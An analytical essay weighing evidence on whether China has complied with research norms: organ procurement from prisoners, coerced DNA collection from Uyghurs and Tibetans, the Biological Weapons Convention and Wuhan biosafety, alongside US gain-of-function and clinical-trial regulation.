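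The team fitted China's figures to a quadratic curve, y = ax² + bx + c, where x is the year and y is the number of donors or transplants. They measured the fit with R², which equals 1 when every point lies on the curve. China scored 0.9993 for donors, 0.9995 for kidney transplants and 0.9989 for liver transplants. The highest score among 50 other countries was about 0.987, more than ten times as far from 1 as China's lowest. Because voluntary donation depends on accidents, grieving families and hospitals that are still training their staff, the team concluded that someone had generated the totals from a formula.

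After Robertson and colleagues had drafted the paper, a Chinese official announced 5,146 donors for 2017, which provided a test of this. With that figure added, the simpler formula y = 108x², where x is the number of years since 2010, fitted almost as well as the full quadratic. They treat this as strong confirmation.

The smoothness of the data is suspicious but not conclusive, and it is weaker evidence than the researchers suggest. The curve they fitted to the years 2010 to 2016 gives about 5,630 donors for 2017, nearly 500 more than officials reported. That formula was therefore replaced with a simpler one, which gives about 6,900 donors for 2018, when the official figure was 6,316. R² also tends to be high for any series that climbs steeply, because the climb is much larger than the yearly fluctuations, and few established transplant systems grow more than a hundredfold in six years.

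The records of the Red Cross Society of China are harder to explain innocently. The society is supposed to witness every donation, and it published running totals of donors and organs. Over ten days in March 2016, these totals grew by 30 donors and 640 organs, or more than 21 organs per donor, which is medically impossible. All later totals included the impossible entry. Three times, the cumulative ratio drifted away from 2.75 organs per donor and then an implausible update brought it back. In one of these updates, the running total of organs fell by 34 while the total of donors rose by 93.

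Manipulation is a better explanation of the Red Cross data than hospitals entering a backlog of old cases, because a backlog would not explain why the ratio kept returning to the same number. Robertson and colleagues also argue that there could have been no backlog, since officials required every organ to go through the allocation system. But that assumes hospitals obeyed, and the same team found major hospitals reporting transplants for which they had no authorisation.

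Even so, invented totals do not show who the donors were. Officials could have inflated the count to exaggerate the reform's success, or recorded prisoners as volunteers. Robertson and colleagues believe some hospitals did the latter, but they say they cannot tell from the data how many organs came from each source. They also found real voluntary donation. Wuhan Tongji Hospital, for instance, appointed a full-time transplant coordinator and reported 176 donors in 2015, up from 98 in 2013. Poor families often received large cash payments for agreeing, which breaks World Health Organization guidelines.

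### Surgeons and the moment of death

Surgeons usually remove a heart while it is still beating, so the donor must already be brain-dead. Before declaring brain death, doctors must check that the patient cannot breathe unaided, which they can do safely only with a tube in the windpipe and a ventilator. If a team inserted the tube only after declaring brain death, the declaration was invalid.

*Execution by organ procurement* (Robertson and Lavee, 2022) searched Chinese surgical reports for this sequence. Robertson and Lavee took 2,838 papers on heart and lung transplants from 124,770 Chinese-language transplant papers, used software to flag suspicious phrases, and read the 310 flagged papers. Of these, 71 described inserting the tube too late or using only a face mask. The operations took place at 56 hospitals, 12 of them military, across 15 provinces. They conclude that in these cases the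 surgeons killed the donor by removing the heart.

The surgeons rarely said who the donors were. Because China had almost no voluntary donors at the time, Robertson and Lavee infer that the donors were prisoners. The inference is not certain for any single operation, and one report described the donor as a brain trauma patient. But it is very unlikely that the donors in all 71 papers were volunteers.

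Busy surgeons may have summarised the steps out of order in some reports, but in others the order is explicit: the team confirmed brain death, then inserted the tube, then opened the chest. An earlier paper, *Human rights violations in organ procurement practice in China*, examines a 2001 operation at a People's Armed Police hospital in Zhengzhou, two years before the first documented diagnosis of brain death in China. The surgeons wrote that they had pumped cold solution into the donor's heart until it stopped beating.

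None of the 71 papers appeared after 2015, so the study is evidence about the old system, not the reformed one. Robertson and Lavee also could not estimate how common such operations were. Robertson worked for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington, which helped fund the study, so a reader might reasonably worry about bias. But he and Lavee published their code and the relevant excerpts, so anyone who reads Chinese can check them.

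### Replies from officials and transplant specialists

Chinese officials deny that hospitals ever took organs from prisoners of conscience, such as followers of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, but they no longer deny that hospitals used other executed prisoners in the past. Nashan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Legal Framework on Organ Donation and Transplantation in China*, write that executed prisoners were the primary source of organs in the early decades and that the practice lasted until the end of 2014. Wang Haibo directs the national allocation system and Huang chairs the national committee on organ donation, so both are defending their own work.

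They argue that current procedures leave no way to transplant a prisoner's organs. Organs may come only from patients who die in intensive care. Doctors independent of the transplant team must declare the death, and at least two-thirds of a hospital ethics committee must approve before surgeons remove any organs. A regulation in force since May 2024 sets fines for organ trading at 10 to 20 times the sum involved. China reported 6,744 deceased donors in 2024, only slightly more than the 6,316 it reported in 2018. The slowdown could mean that a real programme had reached its limits, or that officials had stopped inflating its growth.

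These claims are mostly about rules, while critics' doubts are about practice. Nashan and colleagues cite both of Robertson's studies among the "misunderstandings, criticism, and misinterpretations" of Chinese transplantation, but offer no other explanation for the Red Cross figures or the surgical reports. They acknowledge that no Chinese law explicitly bans donation by executed prisoners, and they argue that condemned prisoners keep the right to consent to it. The international rule specifically excludes that argument. They point out that the United States, Taiwan and Singapore have no explicit ban either, although American authorities have refused every request to donate from death row.

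They also write that the World Medical Association acknowledged in 2024 that China had stopped using prisoners' organs. The resolution quotes the Chinese Medical Association saying so, but contains no finding by the World Medical Association itself that the practice has ended.

Their best evidence of enforcement is a criminal case in Anhui province. In 2018 a man named Shi noticed that the papers for his mother's supposed donation lacked a serial number and an official stamp. The national donation office had no record of her. One of the doctors allegedly offered him 460,000 yuan to keep quiet, and he refused. Six doctors eventually went to prison and the authorities closed two transplant centres, but Shi, rather than the monitoring system, had discovered the breach.

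Some Western specialists accept that China's transplant reform is real. Nancy Ascher and Francis Delmonico, both former presidents of the international Transplantation Society, have credited China with ending unethical organ procurement in 2015 and setting up central oversight. *New Developments in Organ Transplantation in China*, published by ETAC, a group that campaigns against transplant abuse, quotes an e-mail in which former presidents of the society wrote that China's direction was "clearly altered from the past abuses". A critic replies in the same publication that China has to prove this and has not done so. Robertson and colleagues add that international bodies changed their view after pre-arranged visits to only a few hospitals.

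The breach before 2015 is beyond dispute, since Chinese officials now describe it themselves. For later years, there is good evidence that a voluntary system exists and that official figures are unreliable, but no good evidence of how many prisoners' organs, if any, hospitals still use. Compliance since 2015 should therefore count as unknown.

### Police and the DNA of Uyghurs and Tibetans

Forensic geneticists collect DNA from many members of a population to learn how common each genetic marker is. Police need this information to judge how strongly a match links a suspect to a crime scene. Such research is common in many countries, but it requires consent. In Xinjiang, where the authorities monitor Uyghurs through cameras and data systems, a person can hardly refuse an officer who asks for a blood sample.

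Yves Moreau, a computational geneticist at the Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium, has spent years checking these studies and pressing journals to investigate them. By August 2020 he had compiled a dossier of about 80 papers. He told Retraction Watch that more than 100 articles on Tibetan and Muslim minorities had at least one co-author from the Chinese police (*Study of China's ethnic minorities retracted*, 2020).

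Police sometimes supplied the ethics approval as well. The research-integrity blog For Better Science (2021) quotes a paper, later retracted, that cited approval from the ethics committee of the Institute of Forensic Science. The institute belongs to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, so the ministry had in effect reviewed its own research. The journal retracted two more papers by the same team, one of which used samples from 486 people in Xinjiang.

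In other cases, the way researchers had collected the samples raised suspicion. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Unethical studies on Chinese minority groups are being retracted* reports that a 2022 *PLOS ONE* paper on blood from hundreds of Tibetans alarmed Moreau because the team had blotted the blood onto reference cards, a method that police forces favour, and Human Rights Watch had reported a mass DNA-collection programme in Tibet. The journal retracted the paper.

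*Scientific Reports* retracted a study of four populations in Xinjiang after its authors told the editors that a police officer may have been with the team that collected the blood. The editors feared that this had compromised the participants' freedom to refuse, according to the *Retraction Note* (Zhan, Adnan and colleagues, 2024). Two of the authors, Atif Adnan and Dennis McNevin of the University of Canberra, disagreed with the retraction. Nature (2024) corrected its own report on the subject because it had wrongly implied that McNevin was speaking only about China when he described police involvement in such research. Police co-authorship alone therefore does not prove a breach, and the stronger evidence concerns how people came to give their blood.

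The largest group of retractions came in February 2024, when *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* withdrew 18 papers that Moreau had identified. *Retraction: Concordance and characterization of massively parallel sequencing* (2024), the notice for a study of Tibetans, states that the consent documents did not match the research and did not permit public sharing of the data. The journal gave the same reasons in *Retraction: Forensic features and genetic background exploration* (2024) for withdrawing a study of Han Chinese, the country's majority group. Poor consent procedures evidently affected the majority too, though Uyghurs and Tibetans were probably under far more pressure to cooperate.

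Nobody appears to keep an official count of retractions. Journals and reporters had made at least 27 public by November 2025, including the 18 from February 2024. Moreau has listed several times as many suspect papers.

### From a paper to what happened

An audit of papers is most convincing when it relies on details that incriminate the people who reported them. Surgeons who described inserting a breathing tube after declaring brain death had no reason to invent it. They were writing in Chinese for a small group of colleagues and probably never expected anyone to collect their reports.

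Authors who do not mention consent have broken a publishing rule, but concluding that nobody consented requires other evidence. For transplants before 2010, that evidence is the shortage of voluntary donors, who were far too few to supply the organs. For DNA, the evidence is less direct and consists mainly of reports by human rights organisations and witnesses that collection was compulsory. Those reports make coercion likely across a programme, but they cannot establish what happened to a particular person in a particular study.

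Most retractions were also made because proof was missing. *Retraction: De novo Cancers Following Liver Transplantation* (2019) explains that *PLOS ONE* withdrew a study of cancer after liver transplants because the authors insisted that all the organs were donated voluntarily but sent no documents to support this. According to *Retraction: The heart of silk road "Xinjiang"* (2024), *Frontiers in Genetics* retracted a Xinjiang study after the ethics committee named in it could not confirm that it had approved the work. The editors in these cases found that they could not trust the claims of consent, but they did not find that anyone had been forced.

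Consent paperwork can also make research look more ethical than it was. A Uyghur may sign a consent form because a policeman is in the room. When editors require a consent statement, researchers can add one without changing how they work. Readers also cannot check the operations and blood collections that researchers never published.

### Journals, societies and suppliers

In 2012 the editors of the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* condemned the use of executed prisoners' organs, and Caplan, Rockman and Turka announced that the journal would no longer consider papers on human transplants without substantiated donor consent. *Liver International* later retracted a Chinese study of 564 liver transplants whose authors could not convince the editors that none of the livers came from executed prisoners. The journal also banned them for life, according to China Organ Harvest Research Center's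 *International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantations (ISHLT)*. In 2019, after Rogers and colleagues published their review, journals retracted at least 15 more Chinese transplant studies.

The strictest response came from the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation, which since April 2022 has refused all submissions involving organs or tissue from human donors in China. It has promised to review the ban every year until independent evidence shows that the abuses have stopped. The American Public Health Association's *Building a Public Health Response to Organ Transplant Abuse in China* (2021) proposed using the same leverage more widely, by making stricter ethics requirements a condition of academic collaboration and commercial deals. None of these bodies responded to Chinese breaches by loosening its own rules on consent.

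Journals were slow to act, however. They had been publishing the papers that Rogers and colleagues criticised since as far back as 2000, and one publisher only recently retracted a study of transplants carried out between 2002 and 2007, citing duplicated graphs as well as doubts about the donors (*RETRACTION: Identification of Recurrence-Related MicroRNAs*). *Human Genetics* retracted a paper on Chinese ethnic groups in December 2021, after what The Intercept (2021) called a two-year crusade by Moreau. Radio Free Asia's *Researcher concerned about 'unethical' Chinese police and Uyghur DNA research* reports that eight of the 25 editorial board members at *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* resigned in 2021 because the editor was taking too long to explain what she was doing. The journal's 18 retractions came more than two years later.

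European scientists took part in some of the disputed work. A forensic geneticist affiliated with Xinjiang Police College published two studies of Uyghur DNA with colleagues at the University of Copenhagen, according to Radio Free Asia's *Retracted study was based on unethically collected Uyghur DNA samples, experts contend*. For one of them, the authors wrote that Danish law did not require ethics approval. Critics alerted the journal in late 2023. *Retraction of: Sequencing of Human Identification Markers in an Uyghur Population* (2025) reports that an investigation that included the university and the local ethics committee could not establish whether Danish law required approval. The publisher withdrew the paper only in November 2025. Moreau, who works for neither the journals nor a regulator, prompted much of this enforcement.

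Standards also vary between journals. *A 10-year follow up of publishing ethics in China* (Bramstedt and Xu, 2019) examined 11 Chinese journals that publish on transplantation. Most had improved their general ethics rules over the decade, but none had a policy of excluding data from unethical organ donation. Nine of the 11 were listed in MEDLINE, the main American index of medical research, so a Chinese team that one Western journal turns away can still reach international readers. A blanket ban on Chinese transplant papers would go too far, because it would also exclude surgeons who use only voluntary donors.

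Companies and governments have also restricted sales of equipment. The American firm Thermo Fisher said in 2019 that it would stop selling its DNA-identification equipment in Xinjiang, and it later did the same in Tibet. In 2020 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the Institute of Forensic Science, the police body whose ethics committee had approved some of the retracted research. The United States lifted that restriction in November 2023, when it wanted China's help against the fentanyl trade.

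## Virus research and the Biological Weapons Convention

Unlike consent rules, which protect study participants, the norms on dangerous viruses and toxins protect the wider public from weapons and laboratory accidents. The strictest of these norms, the Biological Weapons Convention, binds states, so compliance depends more on the Chinese government and army than on individual scientists.

### A ban without inspectors

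The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection body, binds 189 countries, according to Prior's *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026). Article I bars members from acquiring or keeping germs and toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease, justifies both the type and the amount. It also bars weapons designed to deliver them. Article II requires members to destroy whatever they already had or put it to peaceful use.

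Under the convention, whether research is legal depends on its purpose and the quantities involved, not on which germ is used. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, for example. An army studying a toxin to protect its soldiers uses many of the same methods as one developing it as a weapon, so an outsider who sees only the experiments cannot tell which the army is doing. A member can also run a secret weapons programme for years, as the Soviet Union did.

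In the 1990s members negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and might expose military and commercial secrets. Members still rely largely on annual declarations about their laboratories and defence research, which they have promised, but are not legally required, to submit. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), more than 110 of the 186 members at the time submitted a declaration in 2024. China has submitted one every year since 1989.

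Chinese diplomats have long called for new talks on verification. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes an essay by Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, who counts the lack of a legally binding verification mechanism among the main gaps in protection against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In late 2025 President Trump and a senior State Department official also spoke in favour of using AI to verify the Convention, but none of these statements committed either government to opening its laboratories to inspection.

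### What the State Department alleges

The April 2025 edition of the State Department's annual compliance report to Congress covers conduct in 2024. The department found that China has done research with possible weapons uses, including work on toxins for potential military purposes, which "raises concerns" about compliance with Article I. It also assesses that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and says it does not have enough information to determine whether China ever eliminated it.

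The State Department's wording on China is milder than on some other countries. It uses "violation" when it has determined that a country broke its obligations, and "concern" when it has reason to suspect a breach but factual or legal doubt remains. It accuses Russia and North Korea of violations and says that both have offensive programmes today. Iran, like China, is only a "concern", but the State Department says Iran has not abandoned its intention to develop biological agents for offensive purposes. It makes no such claim about China's present intentions.

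China joined the Convention in 1984, but The Washington Times (2022) reported that the State Department dated China's offensive biological weapons work to as late as 1987. If that is right, China was in breach for about three years, and it remains uncertain whether it later dismantled the programme.

Little of the evidence is public, though secret annexes may contain more. The State Department names two production sites from the old programme, in Beijing and Lingbao, and lists agents that China reportedly turned into weapons, including anthrax, plague and ricin. China has never mentioned either site in its declarations or admitted to any offensive programme. For recent years, the State Department refers to research by military medical institutions and to work on marine toxins that the declarations also leave out, but it names no institute and gives no quantities.

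The Washington Times (2024) described a 2014 journal article, funded by China's national science foundation, that identified anatoxins, saxitoxins and tetrodotoxin as potential biological weapons. The article is weak evidence of a weapons programme. Researchers who want to protect people from toxins also have to work out which ones an enemy might use, and a government with a secret project would have little reason to publish part of it.

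Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, rejected the 2024 edition's findings as false and accused the United States of inventing threats to justify containing other countries. He did not address the two old production sites in his reported remarks. Chinese officials have also avoided discussing the allegations in private. They did not join a video meeting with American arms control officials, citing technical problems. The Washington Times (2021) called this the first such refusal in four years. They refused again the following year.

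The State Department also reviews the United States' own activities, and found that all of them complied with the Convention in 2024. No outside body can confirm that finding or the one on China, so China's present compliance with Article I should count as unknown. China submits its declarations regularly, which many members do not, but they are probably incomplete.

### Biosafety in Wuhan

Laboratories that handle pathogens work at one of four biosafety levels. At level 2, staff wear gloves and coats and use a ventilated cabinet for work that might create a spray. Level 3 adds a controlled airflow that draws air into the laboratory and out through filters. Level 4, for pathogens such as the Ebola virus, requires sealed suits or sealed cabinets.

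China tightened its laboratory safety rules after the SARS outbreak of 2003 and a leak of the virus from a disease control laboratory in Beijing in 2004. The leak led to nine cases and one death. A regulation issued that year ranked laboratories by biosafety level. In 2006 the health ministry listed the level required for each kind of work, such as growing a virus in cells or infecting animals (Xue and Shang, 2022, *Towards Better Governance on Biosafety and Biosecurity*).

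The Wuhan Institute of Virology has a biosafety level 4 laboratory, but Shi Zhengli, who led its coronavirus research, told the journal *Science* in July 2020 that her team had done this work at levels 2 and 3 before the pandemic. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, and other critics consider level 2 far too low for growing or altering bat viruses related to SARS, since some can infect human cells and might spread through the air. Ian Lipkin, a Columbia University virologist who had argued in 2020 that nobody engineered the COVID-19 virus, also objected when he learned of the level 2 work.

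Shi said that her team had followed the rules and had never handled the COVID-19 virus before the outbreak. She said most of the team's bat samples yielded only genetic fragments, and that it had grown very few live bat coronaviruses, none close enough to the pandemic virus to have been its source. If her account of the institute's collection is complete, this is a reasonable answer to the charge that she caused the pandemic. It does not show that working at level 2 was safe, because unsafe work does not always cause an outbreak.

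Critics also cite American diplomats who visited the institute in 2018 and warned Washington that its level 4 laboratory lacked trained staff. That warning is relevant to the institute's general standards, but gives little information about the lower-level laboratories where Shi's team studied coronaviruses. Inspection records, staff health records and an inventory of viruses would help settle the dispute, but the Chinese authorities have not released them for independent checking.

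### The origin of COVID-19 and the missing data

A joint team of international and Chinese experts spent a month in Wuhan in early 2021. It called a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely" but thought the virus might have arrived on frozen food. Fortune (2021) reported that Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, head of the World Health Organization (WHO), did not consider the assessment extensive enough, and that the United States, Britain, Japan and ten other countries criticised it.

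The WHO then appointed 27 scientists to an advisory group on the origins of new pathogens, known as SAGO, which reported in June 2025. According to the WHO, the group's main conclusion was that the weight of the available evidence "suggests zoonotic spillover", meaning that the virus passed to people from bats, directly or through another animal. Health Policy Watch reports that the group ruled out frozen food as an explanation and found deliberate manipulation largely unsupported. The group also considered a laboratory accident, including one during fieldwork. Its chair, Marietjie Venter, said that it could not evaluate this possibility without the necessary data, according to Global News.

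The group also lacked the data to be certain of an animal origin. In a *Nature* article reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the original members write that nobody can be sure when, where and how the virus entered the human population until more information is available.

The WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information on the work and biosafety conditions in the city's laboratories. China supplied none of this to the WHO or to SAGO. The Chinese government denies that it withheld anything important. In an April 2025 white paper, it said it had shared its information openly and suggested that investigators look for the virus's origin in the United States.

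China's secrecy may have broken a binding norm. The International Health Regulations, which China has accepted, require a country that reports an outbreak to keep sending the WHO timely and detailed information, including, where possible, the source of the risk. The words "where possible" leave some room for argument, and the regulations contain no penalty. But this request was specific, and China had years to answer it.

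China's failure to share data is well documented, but it is only weak evidence about the virus's origin, which is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials would withhold such data with a probability of 0.9 after a laboratory accident and 0.75 after an outbreak that began with market animals, which would also embarrass them. Learning that they withheld it would multiply the odds of an accident by 0.9/0.75, or 1.2, raising an initial estimate of 25 per cent to about 29 per cent. Someone who thinks that officials with nothing to hide would gladly have opened the laboratory's records would replace 0.75 with a much lower number, and so would treat the withholding as stronger evidence of an accident.

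Western governments have withheld information as well. According to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*, Tedros said that neither the WHO nor SAGO had been able to see other governments' intelligence reports on the origin, despite asking. Those governments have sources to protect, and China controls far more of the primary evidence, so China's refusal matters more. Still, a government that cites secret intelligence for a laboratory leak is asking others to accept a claim they cannot check.

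### Chinese rules for scientists

While China kept these records closed, it tightened its domestic law. The Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, bans developing, making or possessing biological weapons. It classifies biotechnology research as high, medium or low risk, and requires official approval or registration for high- and medium-risk research. It also bars low-level laboratories from doing experiments that the state's list of pathogens assigns to higher-level laboratories. This would stop a laboratory from choosing a lower level for convenience when working with a listed virus, but a newly discovered bat virus may not be on the list.

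Xue and Shang consider the law an improvement on earlier "measures", which often lacked effective penalties. They describe China's approach as precautionary, meaning that whoever advances a technology must prove that it does no harm. They are less satisfied with how the rules work in practice, because several departments share authority, some provisions are too general, and biologists' awareness of biosecurity remains low. Xue works at Tianjin University's centre for biosafety research, so this criticism comes from inside the Chinese policy community.

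The same centre helped write the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, published in 2021 with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies. The guidelines set out ten principles for codes of conduct. For example, scientists should weigh the possible harm before starting a project and consider the risks of publishing a result. The guidelines grew out of a proposal that China made to the Convention's members in 2016, urging biologists to assess the risks of their work and cancel hazardous projects. Scientists and institutions adopt the guidelines voluntarily, so although they are good evidence that Chinese experts helped shape the international norm, they are not evidence of what any particular laboratory does.

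Chinese researchers also joined an international call not to build mirror bacteria. A mirror bacterium would be made of molecules that are mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and few natural predators could eat it. Nobody can make one yet, but 38 scientists argued in *Science* in December 2024 that researchers should not try unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. The 38 included Chenli Liu of the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University and Xinguang Zhu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

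Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou, whose laboratory builds large mirror-image proteins, was not among them. This does not put him in breach of the norm, since the call was not meant to restrict most research on mirror molecules. For now the norm restricts little of scientists' work. It will be a better test of Chinese and Western compliance once scientists are close to being able to build a mirror bacterium.

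### American oversight of gain-of-function research

Americans have publicly debated gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, for more than a decade. In 2011, scientists in Wisconsin and the Netherlands announced that, with US government funding, they had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The government introduced a policy on such dual-use research in 2012. In 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control mishandled anthrax and may have exposed dozens of colleagues. Within months, the government paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS.

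The US government lifted the pause in 2017 and told a health department panel to review the riskiest proposals. The panel met in private and examined only a handful of projects, and critics thought too many experiments never reached it. A broader policy followed in 2024. Each of these rules depended on federal funding, so a laboratory with only private money could largely ignore them. On paper, China's Biosecurity Law goes further because it binds everyone, but outsiders can discover American failures much more easily.

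American agencies share some responsibility for the research in Wuhan, and if oversight of it was too weak, that was true in the United States as well as in China. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped pay for the research through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit. In one experiment, mice infected with an altered bat coronavirus became sicker than those infected with the original virus. The NIH told Congress in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. Before the experiment, NIH officials had decided the project did not fall under the gain-of-function pause.

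### The order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, other "countries of concern", and countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended such funding in the United States until the government had a new policy. The White House allowed 120 days to write the policy but took more than fourteen months.

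*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) turns the domestic suspension into a ban. Research counts as dangerous if it could seriously harm society and is meant to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or vaccines, widening the range of hosts it infects and reviving an extinct pathogen. A footnote adds mirror organisms, so part of the scientists' 2024 appeal is now a condition of American funding.

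Work that might produce one of these outcomes can still be funded, but only if an independent review body recommends it. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy. If an experiment becomes dangerous, they must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* emphasises that earlier policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens, while this one could apply to any biological agent.

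The foreign restrictions are broader. Federal agencies may not fund any life sciences research, however harmless, in a country of concern, or by institutions or individuals of concern elsewhere outside the United States. Other foreign projects that could pose a threat need an assessment of whether the laboratory meets American safety standards. Computer-only research is generally exempt from the policy unless it involves an entity of concern.

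The government has only partly carried out the order. In the summer of 2025, the NIH suspended dozens of pathogen studies. Research it had flagged as potentially dangerous was still on hold a year later, and will remain so until the agency has its own rules, according to the NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The July policy set deadlines of 18 October 2026 for the review body and 17 November for the guidance for institutions and the list of foreign entities. It is unclear whether the agencies met them. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

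The ban also does not cover privately funded work, a gap the White House acknowledges. An executive order can attach conditions to federal money, but stopping privately funded work would take new legislation (Jones Day, 2026). For now, the government only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and warns that failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for federal money.

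Some microbiologists think the policy already goes too far. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the policy's broad categories would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather see the government invest in safer facilities and better training. Whether he is right depends partly on how the review body separates "dangerous" from "potentially dangerous" research, since officials have to judge how likely an outcome is before anyone has done the experiment.

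### How much of the tightening China explains

Distrust of China explains most of the foreign restrictions, which exclude Chinese institutions because of their location, regardless of how safe a particular laboratory is. The distrust extends well beyond Wuhan. Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security* describes the alarm in Washington when a congressional committee reported on an illegal laboratory run by Chinese nationals in California, which held infectious agents and mice without a licence or safety oversight.

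The domestic ban has older causes. The United States was restricting gain-of-function research in 2014, five years before the first COVID-19 case, after accidents in its own laboratories. The NIH is also rewriting its general biosafety rules to cover all biohazards. In its request for comments, it justifies the change by citing developments in science and does not mention China (NIH, 2026).

Suspicion of a laboratory leak in Wuhan probably explains why the order came in 2025 and was so severe. A few weeks before Trump signed it, the White House replaced a federal COVID-19 website with a page that presented such a leak as the true origin of the pandemic. But people who believed this also blamed American officials for funding the research. Their distrust of the NIH gave them a reason to restrict American laboratories, which distrust of China alone would not have done.

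The administration banned research that makes viruses more dangerous in the United States and encouraged every other country to stop it too. Under the China argument, American scientists would have had to continue the work to avoid falling behind if China did not stop. One likely reason for the ban is that an accident would hurt the country where it happened first, so ending a risky experiment in an American laboratory makes Americans safer whatever happens in Wuhan. Being first to create a more contagious virus also brings no obvious commercial or military advantage.

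Washington has not applied the same reasoning to biotechnology in general. In 2025 a commission chartered by Congress imagined genetically enhanced Chinese soldiers and warned that if China got there first, "we will never catch up". Officials could also revive this argument for virus research through the July policy's fast track, which lets agency heads request a review within 30 days when potentially dangerous work is "critical to national security". If they believed that China was developing a particular pathogen, they could seek approval to study the same one.

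## Clinical trials and the pressure on American drug regulation

The United States restricted its virus research without waiting for China. But it is loosening rules on drug development, and officials openly cite Chinese competition as a reason. They worry most about Phase 1 trials, which test a new drug in a small group of people, often the first to take it, to learn whether it is safe and at what dose.

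### Permission to start

In the United States, the company behind a drug sends the FDA an investigational new drug application, or IND. The application gives the results of laboratory and animal tests, how the company makes the drug, and the plan for the trial. The trial may go ahead after 30 days unless the FDA puts it on hold. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must also approve the trial.

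In China, a company applies to run a trial through the Center for Drug Evaluation, part of the national drug regulator. An ethics committee can review the plan at the same time, and the trial cannot begin until the committee approves it, according to a country profile by NIAID, the American institute for research on infectious diseases. International projects that use Chinese genetic material must also get a licence from the National Health Commission or register with it. The drug regulator used to have 60 working days to decide, but Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials* reports that it now offers a 30-working-day review for eligible innovative drugs. That is about six weeks, so the formal American review is still shorter.

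The American delays come before and after that review. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) cites then FDA commissioner Martin Makary as saying that companies needed about 380 days on average to go from requesting a preliminary meeting to receiving permission, compared with 220 in China. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a reform plan from the US health department (HHS), gives the same 380 days for a shorter period, ending when the company submits its application. Either way, the wait for the meeting takes at most 60 days, and companies spend much of the rest preparing data. Once a company has permission, ethics review and contract negotiations can take up to 13 more months.

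Estimates of how long the trial itself takes also differ. Clinical Trials Arena's *US launches Operation Trailblazer to strengthen clinical trials* puts a Phase 1 trial at seven months on average in China and 17 or more in the United States, with Chinese costs 32 to 52 per cent lower. In FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), an official compares nine months in China with "up to two years" in America. The American figure is a maximum, but the Chinese one may be an average. Both sources find China faster, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

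### Trials that begin with a doctor

China also has a second route, the investigator-initiated trial, which is started by a doctor or hospital rather than a company seeking to sell the drug. An American doctor who wants to test an unapproved drug must normally file an IND, as a company would. In China, the hospital's own academic and ethics committees can approve the trial without a review by the drug regulator. Researchers use this route especially for cell and gene therapies, and a company can use the early results to attract investors or support a later application.

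HHS describes the route as flexible, but with "some tradeoffs around oversight and quality control". Order 818 now covers many of these trials. Zhong Lun's *Regulatory Compliance* explains that the order lets companies sponsor them and requires the sponsor or hospital to pay for treating any injuries.

Two Chinese academics, Xu Anlong and Liu Yu, welcomed the order in Hong Kong Economic Journal's *China's New Biomedical Regulation Changes the Game* (2025), but they called the earlier period one of "wild growth" and listed the independence of ethics committees among the remaining challenges. Xu sits on a national political advisory body, so he has little reason to exaggerate the problem. A committee may find it hard to reject a trial that would bring money and prestige to its own hospital. American hospitals have the same conflict of interest, but the FDA provides a second check.

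### Good Clinical Practice and the 2015 inspections

Good Clinical Practice is the international standard for running clinical trials. The International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and the industry agree on technical rules, first issued its version in 1996. Researchers must follow an approved plan, obtain informed consent, report serious side effects and keep records that let an inspector trace each result back to a patient's file. They must also put participants' rights and safety before the interests of science and society. China joined the council in 2017 and revised its rules in 2020 to bring them close to the international text.

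Before July 2015, China had rules on good clinical practice but enforced them poorly. That month, the drug regulator told the companies behind 1,622 pending applications to check their own trial data, and threatened to punish any that left false data in place. By mid-2017 the campaign covered 2,033 applications, and companies had withdrawn 1,316 of them, nearly two-thirds.

A company might withdraw an application because it had faked data, because records were missing, or because a copy of an existing drug was not worth the risk of a penalty, so critics go too far when they sometimes cite the withdrawals as proof that most Chinese trial data were fake. Inspectors who visited the trials behind 313 of the remaining applications suspected fabrication in 38 of them, or 12 per cent. The share among all the original applications was probably higher, because companies had been confident enough to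 leave these ones in place.

The campaign is evidence of widespread poor conduct before 2015 and serious enforcement afterwards. It does not show how Chinese data compare with American data, because the FDA has not audited its own backlog in the same way.

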